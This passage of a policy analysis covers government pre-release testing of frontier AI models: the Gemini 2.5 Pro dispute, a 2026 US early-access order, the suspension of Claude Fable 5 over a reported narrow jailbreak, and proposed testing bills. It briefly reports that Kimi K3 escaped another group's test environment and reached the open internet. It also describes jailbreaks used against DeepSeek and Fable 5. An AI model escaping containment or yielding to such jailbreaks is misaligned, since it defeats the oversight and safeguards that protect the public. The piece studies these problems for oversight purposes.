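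It is less certain that the three companies broke a promise. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described the deal in general terms, and nobody seems to have published what each company agreed to. The summit's documents do not appear to commit any named company to submitting future models to the British institute. Chris Meserole, who led the industry body Frontier Model Forum, called at the time for "clear standards and best practices", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Without them, a company could think it had agreed to cooperate in general, while a minister thought it had promised to submit its next model.

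OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more closely within the year, after they had signed agreements with the American institute. This may be partly because they could now deal with their home government.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 the complaints were about Google DeepMind, the first company to cooperate. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether either government institute had tested the model. Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In that document, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

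In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their work (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

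Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by UK AISI and others. But Google told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have affected that launch. In April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had explained the missing model card by calling the release "experimental". By then Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, so describing it as experimental did not limit who could misuse it.

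The Seoul commitments are worded loosely enough on outside evaluations that a company could release a model first and share it with a government afterwards. But the companies also made a firmer promise, which PauseAI quotes, to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing their models. Google took five months to confirm UK AISI's role and did so in response to journalists, so the lawmakers had the stronger argument on this point.

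Google DeepMind promised UK AISI "priority technical access" that December, but the term is undefined, so the promise does not clearly rule out the same sequence of events with a later model.

Other developers also left gaps in their safety reporting. In late August, xAI still had no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. These gaps don't show whether a government had tested the models.

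### Who was still outside in late 2026

By late 2026, xAI and Google DeepMind had both signed agreements with CAISI. Meta had said in June that it hoped to sign soon, but it still had no announced agreement. It may have wanted better terms. In the meantime, it benefited from any public trust that its rivals' testing produced, without the work of taking part.

No Chinese developer has announced an agreement with either institute. One might refuse an American request because it would be handing an unreleased model to a government whose commerce secretary had called Chinese systems "adversary AI". It could also expect little in return, since US agencies are unlikely to become customers.

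### Testing without the developer's help

CAISI can learn a good deal from public weights alone. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips in the cloud with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. CAISI (2026) reports that it had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did worst.

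By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. An institute can therefore check a company's claims without the company's help, if the institute has test questions the company has never seen.

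To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students and questions. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results if

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

CAISI reported models' abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, these scores imply success rates of about 75% for Opus 4.6 and about 93% for GPT-5.5.

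The eight-month gap depends on CAISI weighting five subjects equally. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, so a customer who wanted a model only for mathematics would see no such gap.

The institutes can also test safeguards. In the 2025 evaluation, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to respond to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI can test for political bias as well. According to NIST, answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

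Sometimes an institute can finish a test before the weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. This gave companies a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. But the institutes had run only some of their hacking tests, because of how the model was hosted. In August the model escaped another group's test environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna, the Democratic congressman who wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI.

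These methods work much less well on closed models. An institute could test a closed model through a customer account after release, but it would have no helpful-only version or classifier scores, and the developer could close the account. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the institutes tested closed American models with safeguards disabled, presumably with the developers' help.

### Whether the institutes can stay independent

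TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes researchers at the British institute looking for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. But they still need the industry's models. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, evaluators said that current evaluation practices suit companies better than they suit the public or regulators. This can happen even if no one alters a result, because a developer has good reason to help an institute find jailbreaks that engineers can fix, but much less reason to help it find evidence that the model should not be released.

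UK AISI relies on developers for access to their models, but it has still published results that embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell whether it has held back other results to keep good relations.

The Tony Blair Institute argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Engineers would probably share less with a regulator than with a helpful tester. But if "trusted" means trusted by developers, the argument makes UK AISI's independence depend on the companies it is supposed to be independent of.

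Staff who move between the institutes and the companies create a related conflict of interest, because a tester may still own shares in a former employer or hope for a job at the company whose model is being tested. UK AISI hired from DeepMind and other leading developers, which CEPA says helped it win the companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, later left to found an AI company in San Francisco. But an institute that refused to hire from developers would exclude many of the people who best understand these models.

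The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Burns had been in the job for only four days and could well have still been completing that process, so the two accounts differ mainly about why he was replaced.

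It would be reasonable to worry about a former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic and its competitors. The usual remedy is for the director to step aside from decisions about Anthropic, though that would have kept Burns out of a large part of CAISI's work. Removing him also warned other specialists, whom CAISI needs, that having worked at an out-of-favour company could end their time in government.

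It is less clear why Fall left in July. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he was resigning (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna wrote, citing public reporting, that the White House had ousted him too, and asked the department for its reasons.

The Associated Press (AP) reported that some critics of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

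CAISI's work on DeepSeek offers some evidence that it could still publish unwelcome results in spring 2026. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, which suited Lutnick's message. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 tests. But a month later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

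Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons. US courts have struck down some such limits on dismissing agency heads, so requiring the government to explain a dismissal publicly might be legally safer. A multi-year budget would make it harder to punish the centre for an awkward report.

Conflicts of interest among staff need less new law, because US law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules also generally restrict work involving a recent former employer. Both institutes could publish how they apply such rules to their testers, including how many had to withdraw from a test.

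CAISI could also commit in advance to its tests of American models, as it did for DeepSeek V4, and announce at the start of each test when it will publish at least a short result. Outsiders would then notice if a report was missing, so neither a developer nor an official could quietly withhold a bad finding.

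## The 2026 US early-access order and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the government access to the models that are best at hacking before other outsiders get them. Ten days later, his administration's use of export controls led to two Anthropic models being taken off the market. The two actions were legally separate, but any developer planning a launch that summer had to consider both.

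### What the order asks for

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to build a classified benchmark to test how well models can hack, and choose a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

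The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

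The partners are supposed to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find flaws in its control software and fix them before criminals get a similar tool. Another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators agencies should help in this way.

Early access under the order lasts at most 30 days, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet the terms. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, if a developer planned to supply its partners on 31 March, the government could have the model from 1 March, and the public launch might not come until May.

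The threshold determines which models the government wants to see early. It is not a safety standard, and the order contains no pass mark for release and no procedure for delaying a release. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet the threshold.

The early-access part of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This clause limits only what agencies can do under that part of the order. A later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including the power to restrict exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer told to hold back a model could not win a case just by citing the no-licensing clause.

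The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It added that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be a target for attackers. The order provided no new funding, and it was unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark.

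### What the order leaves to CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI had no guaranteed part in the new scheme, although it had signed up three more developers the month before.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, nevertheless describes CAISI as having a role in the framework. It also says the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, before the order existed. A White House official attributed the move to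 problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press described a looser, informal reporting arrangement in November, so the transfer may not have gone ahead as planned. Either way, CAISI's influence over a review now seems to depend on its relations with a few White House officials. This president or a later one could change that without amending the order.

### The unpublished framework

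The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same news, along with plans for a meeting with industry. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the official would not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results.

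OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios's reporting. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details by the day of the meeting. Both reports can be right if the agencies did not circulate the final version after receiving comments.

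*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best public account of the framework's contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers would then see a model close to the one customers will use, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems the testers found.

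If the framework covers only closed models, a developer can publish a model's weights without any review. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese article on the exemption, calls this a strange place to draw the line. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, which makes early review more valuable for an open model. It may not please developers of open models either. Some of them told Fortune (Nolan's magazine) or its sources that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

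The White House planned to share the criteria and test methods only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official quoted by tportal said the White House would not necessarily publish material just because it was unclassified. A company that had not attended the briefing would therefore have to decide whether to take part without reading the terms.

CBS News reported in September that the framework had not been published, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. The same month, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models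 with other governments.

Keeping the test tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but that doesn't justify keeping secret the rules on how long a review lasts, who may use the model during it, or how a developer can challenge a mistake.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch an error. If the benchmark contained a badly built task that weak models could pass by accident, the agency responsible for the task would also declare those models dangerous.

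Under the order, the NSA shares the work on the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult several other officials before making a decision. But those officials all work for the same president, and the order does not require any of them to agree.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's security engineering centre, act as outside assessors. Their staff have the necessary clearances and facilities, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. However, they are funded by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the NSA could pressure them more easily than a developer could, even though they would be checking its work. Government officials would still make the final decision.

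The Federation acknowledges that another layer of review would take time. Even a week would matter, because each model gets at most 30 days. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark between releases and reviewing individual results only when a developer disputes one.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. A bank that fails to get early access currently cannot tell whether the reason was inadequate security or a lack of connections. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly grant one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Published criteria would make such favoritism easier to detect without revealing anything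 about the hacking tests.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic does not give a separate figure for either government.

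No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It therefore tried to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. Customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

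At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. The directive required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other new model, for all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. A credit card or an internet address gives some idea of a customer's location but doesn't show citizenship, and a company account may have hundreds of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic's older models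 stayed available.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Most of what is publicly known about the reasons is what Anthropic inferred. The company believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and said officials had offered only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Programmers routinely ask models to fix flaws in code, but the same request can help an attacker. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who compares the code before and after the fix can see where the flaw was. If the code belongs to someone else who hasn't fixed the flaw, the attacker now knows which part of it to target.

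Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The company complied with the directive but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to everyone.

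Anthropic said it supported giving the government the power to block a model if that power came from a law with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It said this directive met none of those conditions.

Access returned after about 18 days. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) attributes the return to informal negotiations. It is unclear what Anthropic had to change, if anything, and what part CAISI played. CAISI reportedly praised Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests that it examined them at some point, but this does not show whether its opinion helped to end the suspension.

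### Whether the testers missed something serious

The simplest reading of the case is that two governments tested the model for weeks and missed a danger that came to light within three days of launch. Officials would presumably not have disrupted a major American product over something they considered trivial, and they may have had evidence they could not show Anthropic.

The public evidence is weaker. Everything known about the jailbreak suggests it was narrow, and the testers had been looking mainly for universal ones. If Anthropic's description is right, the testers could have known about such narrow jailbreaks and judged them acceptable. If they did, the directive reflected a stricter standard, and more testing against the old one would not have prevented it.

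But that description comes from Anthropic, whose model was suspended, and the company could not be sure it had seen the evidence the government relied on. The quick restoration is equally consistent with a false alarm and with a real flaw that Anthropic fixed in two weeks.

Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak are limited evidence that none exists, even if the testers did their work well. If they spent 2,000 hours and each hour had the same small chance of success, then by the statistical "rule of three" a true rate as high as 3 in 2,000 would still be plausible, or about one universal jailbreak per 670 hours of expert work.

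A hundred skilled people working seven hours each would put in that much time in a day. Most people lack the testers' skill and inside knowledge, and Anthropic can ban those who keep trying, so the real danger was probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Still, a product with hundreds of millions of users will get more hostile attention in its first week than any institute can give it before release.

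An independent team could settle the question by trying the reported method on three systems: Fable 5 as customers had it, Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and GPT-5.5. If the method got no more out of the customer version of Fable 5 than anyone can get from GPT-5.5, the testers missed nothing important. If it got nearly as much as the version without safeguards can provide, they missed a great deal. The government could publish the result without describing the method.

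### What the testing was worth to Anthropic

Another reading is that testing gives a developer no assurance. Anthropic let the government try to break the model's safeguards for weeks before the launch on 9 June, but the government still restricted the model on 12 June, without giving detailed reasons. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, applied the export controls. If CAISI's testers had no serious objection before the launch, that did not stop their own department from restricting the model.

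Testing could not have given Anthropic legal protection, because its agreement with CAISI was voluntary and the order creates no enforceable rights. Even compulsory approval rarely gives a company that kind of protection. Regulators withdraw approved drugs when new side effects appear, and carmakers recall vehicles that met every standard when they were sold. Drug companies normally get a stated reason and a way to contest the decision, whereas the letter Anthropic received on a Friday evening gave no specifics.

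The testing may still have helped Anthropic once the suspension began. Anthropic had results from outside experts to show officials, and some of those officials' colleagues already knew the model. That could have shortened the suspension, though there is no similar case of an untested American model for comparison.

The case is also a poor guide to how the government treats developers in general, because it was already on bad terms with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, but thinks this one has not earned the benefit of the doubt. If the directive was partly a punishment, the quality of the testing would have made little difference.

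### OpenAI waits for permission

The government also targeted OpenAI over the next big release, GPT-5.6. The company had been telling the government about the model and planned to offer it to everyone on 26 June. That week Lutnick telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release it without prior approval, according to a report by The Information cited in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*.

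OpenAI launched a limited preview instead and said publicly that the government had requested this. It told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch, and OpenAI launched publicly the next day, 13 days late.

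The order's text covers only part of what happened to these two companies.

| Stage | Under the order | What happened in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outside release | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the government before launch |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | OpenAI told the government who was taking part |
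| Public release | No government role | OpenAI waited for the government's agreement |
| After release | No government role | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

The Center for American Progress calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the no-licensing clause. That seems fair as a criticism of policy, but the clause legally restricts only the early-access part of the order, and the administration used other powers to issue its directive against Anthropic. It may not have needed any legal power for its request to OpenAI, because OpenAI agreed to it.

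OpenAI had good reason to agree. A critic quoted by Willison (2026) explained that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, a 13-day delay uses up about 11% of it. An 18-day suspension like Anthropic's would use up 15% and also break products customers had already built on the model.

By a rough calculation, the government needed to apply little pressure. If a lost day costs the same before and after launch, a 13-day delay is cheaper than risking an 18-day suspension only if the chance of suspension is above 72% (13 ÷ 18). If each day of suspension costs four times as much as a day of delay, because customers leave and don't come back, the threshold falls to 18%. Two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI could easily have put the chance higher than that.

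### Whether this amounts to approval before release

In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer claimed that US practice amounted to approval before release. Others had made similar claims since the summer. Lee (2026) reached that conclusion on 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, while GPT-5.6's release was pending, and The Economist wrote that preclearance "is exactly what now exists". Adam Conner made the argument for the Center for American Progress and in Lawfare, so those two articles represent one person's opinion.

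The claim is largely right for June and July. A cabinet secretary reportedly told a developer to wait for approval, the developer waited, and the government then agreed to the launch. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported on 10 July that the government had approved the latest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their wide release. The companies had to deal with threats of export controls and with several agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other.

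There is less evidence from later releases. Under a reported policy, American testers see every new frontier model before their British counterparts, which suggests that review is routine. But a review amounts to approval only if the developer has to wait for the result. There seem to be no reports that the government delayed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's hacking features, but said this was because of its own risk assessment.

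Smooth launches would be expected both if the scheme had become voluntary in practice and if developers had learned to settle everything with officials in private before announcing a date. The best test would be a release that the government had opposed or never reviewed. The closest case is Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta released without any announced testing agreement and apparently without punishment. But Meta may have shown the model to officials privately, or the model may have fallen below the classified threshold.

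Officials' statements in the autumn suggest that the government was not already approving every model. In October Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, said developers must test their products before release. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force was still considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. In late November the lawyer Jonathan Tam still classed the cyber evaluations among the administration's voluntary safeguards in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and noted that bills in Congress to require testing had not become law.

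The White House was also pursuing a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the commitments the White House announced that day requires a company to wait for permission before releasing a model.

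Transformer's claim therefore goes further than the evidence from the autumn. The government had openly insisted on approval for one launch, and it had shown with Fable 5 that it could make a developer regret going ahead. This makes refusing a review risky for the largest developers of closed models. The scheme seems fully optional for developers of open-weight models, because the framework reportedly leaves them out.

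A formal licence would in some ways be easier for developers, because they would know the standard in advance and could appeal against a refusal. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call the present approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made by Congress or through normal agency procedures. The government can also make it stricter or looser overnight by telephoning a developer.

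## Proposals to make testing compulsory

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would replace such telephone calls with written rules, but none had become law. Their sponsors broadly agree that someone outside the company should test the most capable models, but disagree about who should do it and whether a bad result should stop a release.

### The American bills

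The American AI Security Act would legally require early access similar to that in the government's order. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline.

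Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them, as well as before customers did. A test just before public release would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill called the SAFE AI Act, on abusive AI-generated images.)

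In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) prefer the Jacobs bill to its two closest rivals but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the length would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess developers and their models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a model's release. Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block a dangerous model.

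Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only the roughly five largest companies would need a verification organisation to assess them continuously, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision. Trahan published a summary of it on 19 November but had not published the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

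The table compares the four bills. Where it says "unclear", the bill's full text may settle the point.

| | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before two House committees | Discussion draft | Announced by early December | Summary published; July version introduced |
| Who tests | NSA | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
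| When | Before release and after major changes | Before internal or outside use | Before release | Continuously for the largest developers (July version) |
| Access | Model, training information, safety tests, release plans | From inside the company; details unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who can block | NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | Commerce Secretary | Government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency (July version) |
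| If the tester is late | Developer may release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Penalty | Unclear | Civil penalties; amount unclear | Unclear | Up to $10 million per violation per day (July version) |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill is the source for the FRONTIER penalty. The bill also provides for court review of emergency orders.

Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, but not to wait for approval or fix anything, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Developers would have to hand over model weights, and the minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in nearly $14 million a day, so it could accept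 the minimum fine as a small cost of launching on time.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require AI developers to submit to testing by the Energy Department. Those that don't comply would be banned from deploying their models and fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That is much deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic has described giving either institute.

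### What the developers propose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed compulsory testing with tight limits on the government's power to block a model. OpenAI's plan centres on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would not be able to stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The institute says the requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

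Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, says evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

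The draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after its experience with Fable 5, but the clause would also protect Anthropic's competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Powers already in force

The European Commission already has some of the powers that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the model complies. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an API or access to its source code.

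The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act does not require a government test before launch, so the Commission is likely to test models that are already on sale. It does not appear to have announced any test under this power yet.

American states have mostly required developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028, and an audit need not include new tests of a model.

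In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws setting standards for independent verification organisations and creating a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he released recommendations that independent testing be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would presumably have to pass new laws to put most of the recommendations into effect.

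### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

The companies have also made stronger voluntary promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic planned to offer them desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI.

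An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a visiting tester would miss. If engineers argued in March about whether a new model was safe to use internally, the evaluator might hear about it that week, while an institute might not see the model until June. However, a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and an evaluator who spends every day with the staff may become reluctant to embarrass them.

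On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Meta had no announced testing agreement with CAISI when it signed.

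On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the deadline does not require them to complete an audit. CNA reports that they are also to announce a process by 31 December for keeping models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027.

An auditor and a government tester also answer different questions. Suppose a developer's rules require a hacking test before every release, and a senior manager's approval if the score is above 60%. An auditor would check the records to see whether the test took place and, if the model scored 70%, whether the manager approved the release. A government tester would run a separate hacking test to find out what the model can do.

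The auditor might give a clean report to a developer that followed its rules but used a test that was far too easy. The tester might discover a dangerous ability without learning that the developer's staff had found it months earlier and broken the rules by not reporting it. The accord could therefore make developers more likely to keep their promises, but it does not replace government testing.

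### The case for compulsion

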